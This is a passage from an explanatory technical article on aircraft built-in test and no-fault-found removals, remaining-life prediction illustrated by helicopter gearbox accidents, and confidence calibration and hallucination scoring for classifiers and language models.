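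A third group of tests would interrupt the unit's work, so a technician starts them on the ground. In a loop-back test, the unit sends a known signal, such as 5 volts, through its output circuit and back into one of its own inputs. If 4.6 volts comes back and the tolerance is 0.1 volts, something in the loop is faulty. When the loop is inside the unit, the test does not check the connector or the aircraft's wiring.

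### What a detection rate counts

A specification for built-in test usually sets three figures:

- *Detection rate*: the share of faults that the test reports.
- *Isolation rate*: the share of detected faults that the test traces to one replaceable unit, a box that a mechanic can swap at the aircraft.
- *False-alarm rate*: how often the test reports a fault that does not exist, usually per flight hour.

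The test detects 98% of faults and isolates 90% of those to the right unit, so the mechanic can go straight to that unit for 88% of all faults.

The detection rate depends on which faults the engineers count. They normally list the ways each part can fail, then work out which of those failures the test would report. Suppose the list has 200 entries and the test covers 196, or 98%. If 500 failures occur in service and 100 are of kinds missing from the list, the test might catch only 392, or 78%. The four entries the test doesn't cover can also account for more than 2% of failures, because some failures are far more common than others.

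According to the ATSB, the air data unit that sent false values on Qantas flight 72 had a built-in test that could detect almost all potential problems, including those Airbus had identified. The unit had no test for the problem that occurred, in which the processor probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* says that the unit confused altitude with angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent the false air data as valid.

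Investigators know of only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit, and the design met Airbus's specification for undetected failures. A test for this fault would therefore have barely changed the detection rate. The manufacturer later modified the self-test to make it more likely to detect the fault.

The requirement for the American F-35 fighter has a similar restriction. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the detection rate as the percentage of correct detections among "detectable failures". It separately reports the share of mission-critical failures that the system can detect at all. In February 2017, both figures were 96% for the newest software. If they applied to the same failures, the system would catch 96% of 96%, or about 92%, of them.

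### False alarms on the F-35

A briefing from PHM Society (2009) lists the elimination of false alarms among the reasons for choosing the F-35's diagnostic technology. The table compares preliminary figures for aircraft with Block 2 software, an earlier version, against the requirements. These aircraft flew most of the hours in the samples.

| Measure | Requirement | June 2015 | April 2016 | February 2017 |
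|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98% | 73% | 88% | 90% |
| Electronic faults isolated to one unit | 90% | 69% | 64% | 84% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Flight hours between false alarms critical to flight safety | 450 | 543 | 537 | 878 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | None | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Annual report | | DOT&E, 2015 | DOT&E, 2016 | DOT&E, 2017 |

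Detection improved considerably, but false alarms remained far too common. In February 2017 there was one for every 43 minutes of flight, 70 times the permitted rate, or about 3,700 over the 2,634 flight hours in that sample. False alarms critical to flight safety were rare enough to meet the requirement in all three years.

The true false-alarm rate was higher than the recorded one because the programme counted a false alarm only if a mechanic signed off a work order stating that the problem had not occurred. DOT&E explains that a supervisor who recognized a false alarm could cancel the fault code without opening a work order. It also warned that poor diagnostics can make maintenance staff less responsive to real faults.

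By 2017 the programme was testing a filter to suppress known false alarms and the extra codes that a single failure could generate. DOT&E predicted that the filter would not be enough to meet the requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) describes a February 2024 test report that followed six years of combat testing. According to The Spokesman-Review, the diagnostics still gave one false alarm per hour. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, said that almost 90% of its components perform better than required, a reply that does not address how often the diagnostics are wrong.

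### Units that pass on the bench

A false alarm can lead a mechanic to replace a healthy unit, which then passes its bench test in the workshop. Airlines call this "no fault found". On the F-35, DOT&E found that such parts went back to the manufacturer and added to the backlog of an already overloaded repair system. From February to September 2017, at least 20% of the fleet was out of action for lack of spare parts, and these removals were one of several causes.

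Estimates generally put the share of aircraft electronics removals with no fault found between 20% and 50%. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* describes three methods of identifying such cases from maintenance work orders. Together the methods classified 23.7% of the orders as no fault found, while the highest figure from a single method was 20.35%. The difference suggests that the result depends partly on how researchers read the records.

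NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment* adjusts an airline association's estimates for inflation and puts the cost of the problem at roughly $150,000 in maintenance per aircraft in 2017. *A research study of no fault found* (Hockley and Lacey, 2016) reports that the problem continues to reduce the availability of Royal Air Force aircraft. It was already known in 1996, when the Avionics Maintenance Conference's *No Fault Found* presented the final report of a task group set up to find the causes.

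A unit that passes a bench test may still be faulty. Baker (2019) calls "no fault found" a "delaying excuse" that leaves the real fault undiagnosed. That is true of some removals, but "no fault found" entries have several different causes.

A bench test can miss an intermittent fault, such as a cracked solder joint that opens for a few milliseconds when it vibrates or warms up. Suppose a joint opens about once an hour and the test lasts 20 minutes. The chance that it opens during the test is 28% (1 − e^(−1/3)). A tester that checks 500 circuits one after another during that time spends 2.4 seconds on each, so its chance of catching the fault is about 1 in 1,500.

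The bench also differs from the aircraft. It stands still at room temperature, has a steady power supply and may only simulate the neighbouring equipment. A unit that fails in cold air or during a voltage dip can work perfectly on the bench.

Sometimes the test on the aircraft is too strict. If its limit is three standard deviations from the normal value, a healthy unit fails about 0.27% of checks. An aircraft that makes 100 independent checks per flight would produce a false report about once every four flights.

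The mechanic may also remove the wrong unit. In April 2016, the F-35's Block 2 diagnostics traced only 64% of electronic faults to one unit. If mechanics removed two units for each of the other faults, they would send 136 units to the workshop for every 100 faults, and 36 of those units (26%) would pass testing there even with no false alarms.

Pressure to depart on time encourages such removals. In Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005), a Honeywell executive says that some airlines send in two or three units for a single pilot report. For the airline, the cost of the extra removals "pales in comparison to delaying an aircraft". The supplier pays much of that cost under warranty. AviationPros' *Component No Fault Found* defends the mechanics. When an aircraft has diverted because of a fault that no longer appears, replacing one likely unit at a time would mean removing fewer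 working units, but it risks a second diversion.

Maintenance records can help to separate these causes:

| Cause | Likely pattern in the records | Way to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent fault | The same unit returns from different aircraft | Monitor its circuits while shaking and heating it |
| Bench unlike the aircraft | Failures cluster in cold, vibration or low voltage | Recreate those conditions on the bench |
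| Limit too strict | Many units of one type fail by a small margin | Compare the limit with readings from healthy units |
| Wrong unit blamed | The complaint stays with the aircraft after the replacement | Test the wiring and neighbouring units |
| Pressure to depart | Several units come off for one complaint, often during short stops | Compare with removals during overnight maintenance |

### What this could cost a fleet

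Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft and removes 20 electronic units from each per year. If 40% of the 2,000 removals end with no fault found, those 800 removals, at $10,000 each for transport, testing and spare units, cost $8 million a year, or $80,000 per aircraft. That is about half of NCMS's estimate.

Suppose that 600 of those 800 units were healthy and 200 had a real intermittent fault. The workshop certifies all 800 as fit for use, so the airline puts a faulty unit back into service 200 times a year. If the bench catches such a fault only one time in five, each faulty unit passes four times on average before a technician finds the fault, so the 200 passes could come from just 50 units.

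Such faults can be dangerous. Jensen (2005), in *Editor's Note*, cites the fatal 1992 crash of COPA Airlines flight 201 in Panama, in which the pilots' response to an intermittent position indicator was a suspected factor. Jensen's source is a report by the president of Universal Synaptics, which makes equipment for finding intermittent faults.

### Fewer false alarms, and the effect on misses

A persistence time, like the one for disagreements between sensors, reduces false alarms from electrical noise but can hide an intermittent fault. Counting repeated events can work better. Suppose a real intermittent fault causes a disturbance on 30% of flights, and harmless noise does so on 1%. These are the chances of a report within ten flights:

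| Rule | Healthy unit reported | Faulty unit missed |
|---|---|---|
| Report after one affected flight | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Report after two affected flights | 0.4% | 14.9% |

The second rule removes more than 95% of the false reports but misses about five times as many faulty units. It would be a poor choice for detecting a fault that could cause an accident the first time it appears.

Equipment can also record the temperature, vibration, voltage and sensor readings when a fault occurs. The technicians who advised the Lufthansa A321 crew had such a record of the angles of attack. F-35 mechanics sometimes had much less information. DOT&E found that a failed self-check of the aircraft's vehicle systems produced no specific fault code, and that final answers to requests for engineering help took several days on average. Technicians miss fewer faults in the workshop when they can use a recording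 to recreate the conditions, but the recording does not help the built-in test detect more faults. If the equipment records only when it reports a fault, it has no record of the faults it fails to detect.

Tracking each unit by serial number can reveal which ones are repeatedly returned. *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found* argues that a unit probably has a physical fault if, as it ages, it fails more often or passes the bench test more often after removal.

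In the fleet example, the airline could withdraw any unit that passes the bench test for the third time in a year. With 5,000 units in service and 600 removals of healthy ones spread randomly, it would withdraw only about one healthy unit a year. Of the 50 faulty units, about 26 would pass three times, assuming they returned quickly enough, and the bench would already have caught the rest. The airline would put faulty units back into service about 72 times a year instead of 200. The rule works only if the workshop and the airline share their records, since either may have only part of a unit's history.

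Intermittent-fault testers monitor many circuits at once, often while a machine shakes or heats the unit. In the bench example, watching all 500 circuits for the full 20 minutes would raise the chance of catching the fault from 1 in 1,500 to 28%. If shaking made the joint open ten times as often, the chance would be 96%.

The evidence from practice is thinner than one might expect from these figures. Huby, Cockram and Baker report in *Developing the Use of Neural-Network Test Technology from Avionics to Wiring Systems* that one such tester had a significant impact in a US case study, but they wrote for Copernicus Technology, which supplies testing equipment. NCMS describes a more neutral way to compare products, using an emulator that produces artificial intermittent faults so engineers can see which testers find them. NCMS also notes that intermittent faults become identifiable only after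 significant deterioration, so even a good tester will miss some at an early stage. A very sensitive tester may reject units whose brief interruptions would never have affected the aircraft.

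## Predicting how long a machine will remain fit for use

Built-in test looks for faults that already exist. Many mechanical parts wear or crack gradually while still working, which allows an earlier warning. Prognostics uses signs of this damage to estimate remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles left before a component stops meeting its requirement. With a good estimate, mechanics can order a replacement and choose a convenient day to fit it.

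The calculation has five steps.

1. *Measure a symptom.* Damaged gears vibrate differently and shed metal into the oil. A failing bearing may run hot, and an ageing battery's internal resistance rises.
2. *Reduce the measurements to a health indicator*, a single number that should change steadily as the damage grows. If a gear turns 20 times a second, a damaged tooth disturbs the vibration 20 times a second. Averaging the signal over many revolutions cancels most of the vibration from other parts, and the strength of what remains can serve as the indicator.
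3. *Fit a growth law* to the readings so far.
4. *Project the law to a failure threshold*, the value at which the part no longer meets its requirement.
5. *Report the remaining life with a range.* Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010), in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, call prognostics meaningless unless it accounts for uncertainty.

### A crack measured six times

Suppose inspectors measure a crack every 100 flight hours and have to replace the part before the crack reaches 10 mm. From 0 to 500 hours, they read 1.0, 1.6, 2.1, 3.5, 4.8 and 7.4 mm. The crack grows by a roughly constant percentage, so the logarithm of its length *a* lies close to a straight line:

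ln *a* = *c* + *bt*

The predicted crossing is at *T* = (ln 10 − *c*)/*b*. A least-squares fit to the first four readings gives *c* = 0.012 and *b* = 0.00403 (growth of about 0.4% an hour), so the predicted crossing is at 568 hours.

If each reading is typically wrong by 10%, the fitted line has a 95% band around it of

± 1.96 × 0.10 × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²),

where *n* is the number of readings and *t̄* is their average time. The band widens with distance from the readings. The times at which its upper and lower edges reach 10 mm give the range for the crossing. Suppose the crack actually gets there at 560 hours:

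| Latest reading | Predicted crossing | Predicted remaining life | 95% range | True remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 h | 612 h | 412 h | 270–719 h | 360 h |
| 300 h | 568 h | 268 h | 190–388 h | 260 h |
| 400 h | 582 h | 182 h | 126–257 h | 160 h |
| 500 h | 579 h | 79 h | 39–128 h | 60 h |

The range narrows from 449 hours to 89 as readings accumulate and the projection gets shorter, but as a share of the remaining life it is no narrower at 500 hours than at 200. At 500 hours, the lower end of the range is 39 more hours. A cautious mechanic would plan for that and remove the part before the next inspection, which is 100 hours away.

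The range covers only measurement error. If the aircraft starts carrying heavier loads, the crack will grow faster than the fitted law predicts, and the true crossing may come before the earliest time in the range.

### Where the growth law comes from

A physics-based model derives the law from the mechanism of damage. For cracks, engineers often use the Paris law:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*

Here *N* is the number of load cycles, *C* and *m* are constants of the material, and Δ*K* measures how strongly each cycle stresses the crack tip. Under a steady load, Δ*K* is roughly proportional to √*a*, so *m* = 2 gives the exponential growth in the example. Many steels have an *m* closer to 3, so their cracks grow faster than exponentially, and a straight line fitted to the early logarithms would predict the crossing too late. A physics-based model needs few past failures, but it requires the loads,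 the material constants and the shape of the crack. It cannot predict a type of failure that it does not include.

Statistical models fit a curve or a random process to the histories of similar parts. They require less knowledge of the failure mechanism and usually produce a range for the remaining life as part of the calculation, but they can mislead when one part operates under harsher conditions than the others.

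Learned models, such as neural networks, learn the relation between many sensor readings and remaining life from data. They need many complete histories that end in failure, and they can predict poorly for a machine unlike those in the training data. Ramasso and Saxena's *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* sorts the data-driven methods for one set of simulated engines into three groups. Some predict remaining life directly from the sensor readings, some calculate a health indicator first, and some search a library of past engines' histories for ones that resemble the current engine's. The last approach won NASA's 2008 prediction contest.

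### Measuring a useful prediction

Averaging prediction errors gives a mistake made 400 hours before failure the same weight as one made 40 hours before. Saxena and colleagues therefore propose measures that track a prediction over time.

The *prognostic horizon* is the time between the first sufficiently accurate prediction and the actual failure. A prediction is sufficiently accurate if its error is no more than a fraction α of the part's whole life. In the crack example, the part fails at 560 hours, so an α of 5% allows an error of 28 hours. The prediction made at 200 hours is off by 52 hours and the one made at 300 hours is off by 8, so the horizon is 560 − 300 = 260 hours. That is enough time if a replacement takes 150 hours to arrive. Engineers can calculate the horizon only after the part has failed, so they can use it to choose a prediction method, but a mechanic cannot use it to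 check whether today's prediction is accurate.

*α–λ accuracy* is stricter, because the permitted error shrinks with the remaining life. At a chosen fraction λ of the time from the first prediction to failure, the predicted life *r* has to satisfy

(1 − α)*r*\* ≤ *r* ≤ (1 + α)*r*\*,

where *r*\* is the true remaining life. With α = 20%, the prediction at 400 hours passes, since 182 lies between 128 and 192. At 500 hours the limits are 48 and 72, and the prediction of 79 fails. The test can also require a minimum share of the predicted probability to lie within the limits. At 400 hours that share is just under 60%, so a designer who demanded 80% would reject this prediction too.

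*Relative accuracy* replaces the pass-or-fail result with a number, 1 − |*r*\* − *r*|/*r*\*. It falls from 0.97 at 300 hours to about 0.7 at 500 hours.

None of these measures distinguishes early predictions from late ones, although an early one wastes some of the part's life and a late one can let it fail in use. The 2008 contest did make that distinction. NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* asked entrants to predict the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines and penalized late predictions more heavily. If *d* is the predicted life minus the true life, in cycles, each engine adds

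- e^(−*d*/13) − 1 when the prediction is early (*d* < 0), or
- e^(*d*/10) − 1 when it is late (*d* ≥ 0).

A perfect set of predictions scores zero. A prediction that is 10 cycles late adds 1.7 points and one that is 10 cycles early adds 1.2, but at 50 cycles the penalties are 147 and 46. A single prediction that is 65 cycles late adds 664 points. The best entry on the test set scored 512 in total for all 218 engines, according to Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*.

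Entrants capped their predictions to limit the penalty for late ones, one of them at 130 cycles. The organizers had anticipated this and changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final set. The best score on that set was 5,636 for 435 engines, or 13 points per engine instead of 2.3. The runner-up had a smaller average error than the winner, 15.4 cycles against 16.2, but its score was 19% worse. A large penalty for late predictions can change which method looks best, so a buyer should check that the penalty reflects the actual cost of a late replacement.

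### From simulated engines to real fleets

Researchers still rely heavily on these engines, known as C-MAPSS after NASA's simulator. Because a nearly new engine shows little wear, they often count any remaining life above 125 cycles as 125 when they calculate the error. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, examined how much this convention affects the results. Under it, three of four published methods had typical errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When Chen and colleagues had the four methods rebuilt to predict the true remaining life of the same engines, the errors were 31 to 37 cycles, or about a week for an aircraft that flies five times a day.

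The rebuilt methods still had errors of 25 to 34 cycles on engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the cap has no effect, so the difference did not come only from nearly new engines.

The same study gave AI coding agents two hours to build a predictor for each of 24 public datasets, then tested the predictors on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. Predictors built by the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had on average 43% less error than a simple baseline. Only 6 of 30 implementations of published methods beat Astra's designs. But nearly one in ten of Astra's predictors was worse than the baseline, so a plant would still have to test each one on its own machines.

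These tests measure transfer to another unit in the same dataset. Transfer from a simulator to an airline's fleet is harder, because the simulator's designers chose how the damage grows. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* explains that they made each engine lose flow and efficiency exponentially, starting from a random level of wear. A model can score well by learning that rule, even if real engines don't follow it. C-MAPSS also reduces each flight to one snapshot of the sensors. Its successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates whole flights from recorded profiles of real flights, as *CruiseBench* (2026) describes, but the degradation is still simulated.

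Data from machines in operation make up only about 24% of the data in recent work, according to *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026). Laboratory tests partly make up for this shortage, but they involve few machines. One bearing dataset listed in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) has six training bearings, which lasted 4.4 hours on average. Their lifetimes had a standard deviation of 47% of the mean, so the mean itself is uncertain by about 19%. Bearings in service often last thousands of hours, and a model trained on such a short test may not recognize slower damage.

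### Debris that reached the detector, and debris that did not

Helicopter gearboxes show how monitoring can succeed and fail in the field. When the surface of a bearing wears out, flakes of metal break off, a process called spalling. The oil carries some flakes to a magnetic plug. If they bridge a gap in the plug, they close an electrical circuit and set off a warning in the cockpit.

According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018), detectors in Airbus Helicopters' gearboxes usually caught spalling in daily service, and mechanics removed the component if the spalling persisted. The detectors gave enough notice for a repair as long as the damage shed debris well before the part broke, but they did not estimate the part's remaining life. Airbus Helicopters regarded spalling as a matter of cost and reliability rather than safety.

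On 29 April 2016 that assumption proved wrong for LN-OJF, an H225 helicopter (then called the EC 225 LP) carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen. It was cruising at 2,000 feet when a gear in the main gearbox broke, with no prior warning to the crew. The gearbox seized and broke apart, and the main rotor separated. All 13 people aboard died.

The broken part was one of eight second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear and have bearings inside them. A fatigue crack started at a microscopic pit in the bearing surface, grew beneath the surface, and then turned outwards through the gear, shedding little metal. The investigators found three spalls that had released 28 mm² of debris before the final break-up.

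The maintenance rules required mechanics to remove the gearbox once they collected 50 mm² of debris, or a single particle above a certain size. But a test showed that the detection system caught only 12% of the particles from this part of the gearbox. At that rate, it would have caught about 3 mm² of LN-OJF's debris, and the gear would have had to shed more than 400 mm² before mechanics collected 50 mm². They inspected the detectors six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours, the last time about 15 hours before the accident, and found no metal.

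The helicopter also had a vibration monitor, which recorded no unusual trend. The investigators concluded that the monitor, as designed, could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears. Planet gears move around inside the gearbox, so their vibration reaches the sensors on the housing by a changing path through other parts. Researchers have found that sensors inside the gearbox detect damage better, but the equipment they used was not suitable for service.

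A better growth law would not have helped, because neither indicator tracked the crack's growth. Even a suitable indicator might have left little time to act. The manufacturer had inspected the gears 260 flight hours before the accident, so the crack probably developed within that period. In laboratory tests on a different type of steel, cracks grew slowly for the first 80% of the life and then accelerated. If the same proportion applied to this gear, the fast phase lasted at most 52 flight hours, about the interval between detector inspections.

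Seven years earlier, a similar fracture had destroyed another Super Puma, G-REDL, off Scotland, killing 16 people. Mechanics had found a magnetic particle 36 flying hours beforehand but did not recognize it as a sign of a failing gear. FlightGlobal reports that the crew's first warning was a drop in oil pressure 20 seconds before the rotor separated. Airbus Helicopters and EASA responded mainly by trying to improve debris detection, but did not establish how much of the debris the system caught.

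After the second accident, a new magnetic plug raised the capture rate to 50%, and Airbus Helicopters shortened the gears' permitted life. The investigators thought these measures reduced the risk but did not guarantee that a similar crack would shed enough debris in time. They doubted that an adequate warning system was possible for such failures and recommended that EASA require gearboxes in which no single internal failure is catastrophic.

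### Parts that mechanics replace before they fail

Prognostic models need records of parts that ran until they failed, but good maintenance removes most parts before then. Fewer than 10% of the second-stage planet gears reached their intended operating time, because mechanics removed the rest when they found dents, corrosion or pitting. Between the two accidents, Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any of the scrapped gears to look for cracks beneath the surface. Some may have had the early stages of the same kind of fracture that destroyed the helicopter LN-OJF, but nobody can now tell how many.

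Even when machines fail, operators may lack the right sensors or be unable to share their data. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* describes the shortage of suitable validation data as the most frequent obstacle to certifying the technology.

Parts that have not failed still provide some information about service life. Suppose that 5 of 100 parts fail after an average of 600 hours, and that mechanics remove the other 95 in working order at 1,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the correct estimate of average life is the total hours flown divided by the number of failures, 98,000/5, or 19,600 hours. Averaging only the failed parts would give 600 hours. Statisticians call the 95 incomplete histories censored, because those parts are known only to have lasted at least 1,000 hours. Rapid wear might still have begun at 1,100.

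The calculation also assumes that mechanics remove parts for reasons unrelated to their condition. But mechanics removed the planet gears because of visible damage, so those gears may have been closer to failure than the ones left in service. An analyst who assumes they were no closer to failure could overestimate how long the fleet's gears will last.

With so few failures, the estimate can depend on which machines the analyst counts as similar. In 2017 Airbus Helicopters estimated that, with the new safeguards, the probability of an undetected planet-gear fatigue failure was 4.3 per billion flight hours. The company based this figure on experience with three helicopter models. The Accident Investigation Board Norway objected that one of them had a different gear design, in which damage probably showed up earlier. Excluding that model would have raised the estimate to 28 per billion.

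## Estimating the chance that a model's answer is wrong

A prognostic model can report a range around its prediction. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually reports something that looks even more convenient, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. Suppose such a classifier examines photographs of turbine blades and labels each blade sound, cracked or corroded. Its last layer gives each label a score *z*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

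*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The formula doesn't ensure that the blade has an 84% chance of being sound. Doubling all three scores would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the top figure to 98%. Training can inflate the scores in this way because it rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once the network classifies nearly every training photograph correctly, larger scores still improve its training result, but they don't make it more accurate on new photographs.

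### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To check this, an engineer groups answers by confidence and compares each group with the truth. Here are ten blades:

| Stated confidence | Blades | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
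| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5 percentage points. Ten cases are far too few for a real test. A group of five labels can be 80% or 100% correct but not 95%, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap. Wide groups can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

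Calibration alone does not make a useful monitor. A classifier that reported 70% confidence for every blade and labeled seven of the ten correctly would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help identify the three wrong labels. Its AUROC for finding wrong labels would be 0.5. The badly calibrated classifier in the table does better, with an AUROC of 0.62.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence in deep networks. One 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5% on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a very simple correction, reduced it to 1.3%. The engineer divides every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, and chooses *T* so that the probabilities fit a separate set of labelled cases. With *T* = 2, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and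 the top label's probability falls from 84% to 63%. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, because the same label still has the highest score.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some newer image models were well calibrated without any correction, so large networks need not be overconfident.

### Ensembles and changed conditions

A temperature chosen on clear photographs may be wrong for a camera with a dirty lens. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured calibration on images that they rotated, blurred or otherwise corrupted in steps. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased, and models that were well calibrated on clean images were not reliably well calibrated on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling helped on clean images but lost much of its benefit on corrupted ones.

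Ensembles held up best in most of the tests. To build one, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three networks give the label "sound" probabilities of 98%, 60% and 40%, the ensemble reports 66%. The networks tend to agree on familiar images and differ on strange ones, so averaging lowers the confidence on strange images, as it should. Five networks gave most of the benefit and needed about five times as much computing as one.

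Like redundant sensors, the networks in an ensemble can all fail for the same reason. They learn from the same photographs, so if none of those showed a certain kind of crack, all five may classify a blade with that crack as sound with high confidence. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem from estimating confidence.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. For a 90% guarantee, the simplest version works like this:

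1. Collect 99 labelled photographs that the network did not see in training.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true label. A high value means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For each new photograph, report every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%.

The blade with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets the single label "sound". A blade with 55%, 40% and 5% gets "sound or cracked". A set with two labels can signal that a mechanic should look at the blade.

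The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new photograph and the 99 old ones is equally likely. The new photograph's value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network will produce many large sets.

The 90% is an average over all photographs. Suppose that 80% of them are well lit and their sets contain the true label 95% of the time. For the other 20%, which are poorly lit, the figure is 70%. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. Then the airline moves the inspections to a darker hangar:

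| Share of poorly lit photographs | Sets that contain the true label | Sets that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% |

The network and its limit are unchanged, and the software still reports 90%. Like a satellite receiver's protection level, this figure is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold.

The engineer could calculate a separate limit for dark photographs, which restores the guarantee if the software can measure the light and has enough dark photographs to calibrate on. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead loosens the limit after each miss and tightens it after each success. This handles unforeseen changes, but someone has to find out the blades' true condition soon after each prediction.

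### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains when it is below. Engineers describe the result with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A plot of one against the other as the threshold moves is the risk-coverage curve. These are three points on the curve for 1,000 blades:

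| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 150 | 15% |
| 70% | 80% | 56 | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 2% |

An airline that tolerates an error rate of 2% would choose the last row and have people inspect the other 500 blades. It can use the curve to make this choice even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because only the ranking of the cases matters. But the curve is an estimate. With 10 errors in 500 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%, and a change in conditions can move it further.

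At the 90% threshold, the 10 wrong answers are misses. The 360 blades that the model abstains on but would have labelled correctly are false alarms. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores abstention with equivalent counts. Precision is the share of abstentions that avoided an error, here 140 of 500, or 28%. Recall is the share of all potential errors that the model avoided by abstaining, here 140 of 150, or 93%.

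### Confidence scores for language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so getting a confidence score from it is harder. Researchers have tried four main sources for this score.

*Token probabilities* require no extra computation, but they depend on the wording of an answer as well as the fact it states. If a model gives 50% to "Canberra", 30% to "It is Canberra" and 15% to "The capital is Canberra", no answer scores above 50%, although the model has put 95% on the same city. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since a sentence of 20 tokens with 95% probability each has a total probability of only 36%.

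*Stated confidence* is a percentage that the model writes when a user asks for one. This method works with any model, but the percentage is generated text, and it will match how often the model's answers are correct only if training has made it do so.

*Agreement among repeated answers* avoids the wording problem if answers with the same meaning count as the same answer. If eight of ten answers name Canberra, the score is 80%. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for a measure of this kind, against 0.69 for a version that compared only the wording. Generating repeated answers multiplies the computation required, and the method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

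*Classifiers trained on internal activations* predict whether an answer is wrong from the numbers inside the network while it produces that answer. Training a classifier requires a large collection of right and wrong answers, and it may do poorly on topics outside that collection. It also needs access to the network's internals, so *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* could not apply its version to ChatGPT.

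Further training can make a model's confidence signal less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but clearly less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred responses.

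### Why a language model guesses

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two parts, one about pretraining and one about tests.

A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea of counting the items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed.

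The bound extends the main result of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In that paper, a calibrated model is one that reproduces the statistics of its training text, so the result does not apply to a model later trained to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

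Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training has not removed these errors because most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model always does better on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way, and developers choose training methods partly by the test scores they produce.

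Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 75% the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%:

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
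|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
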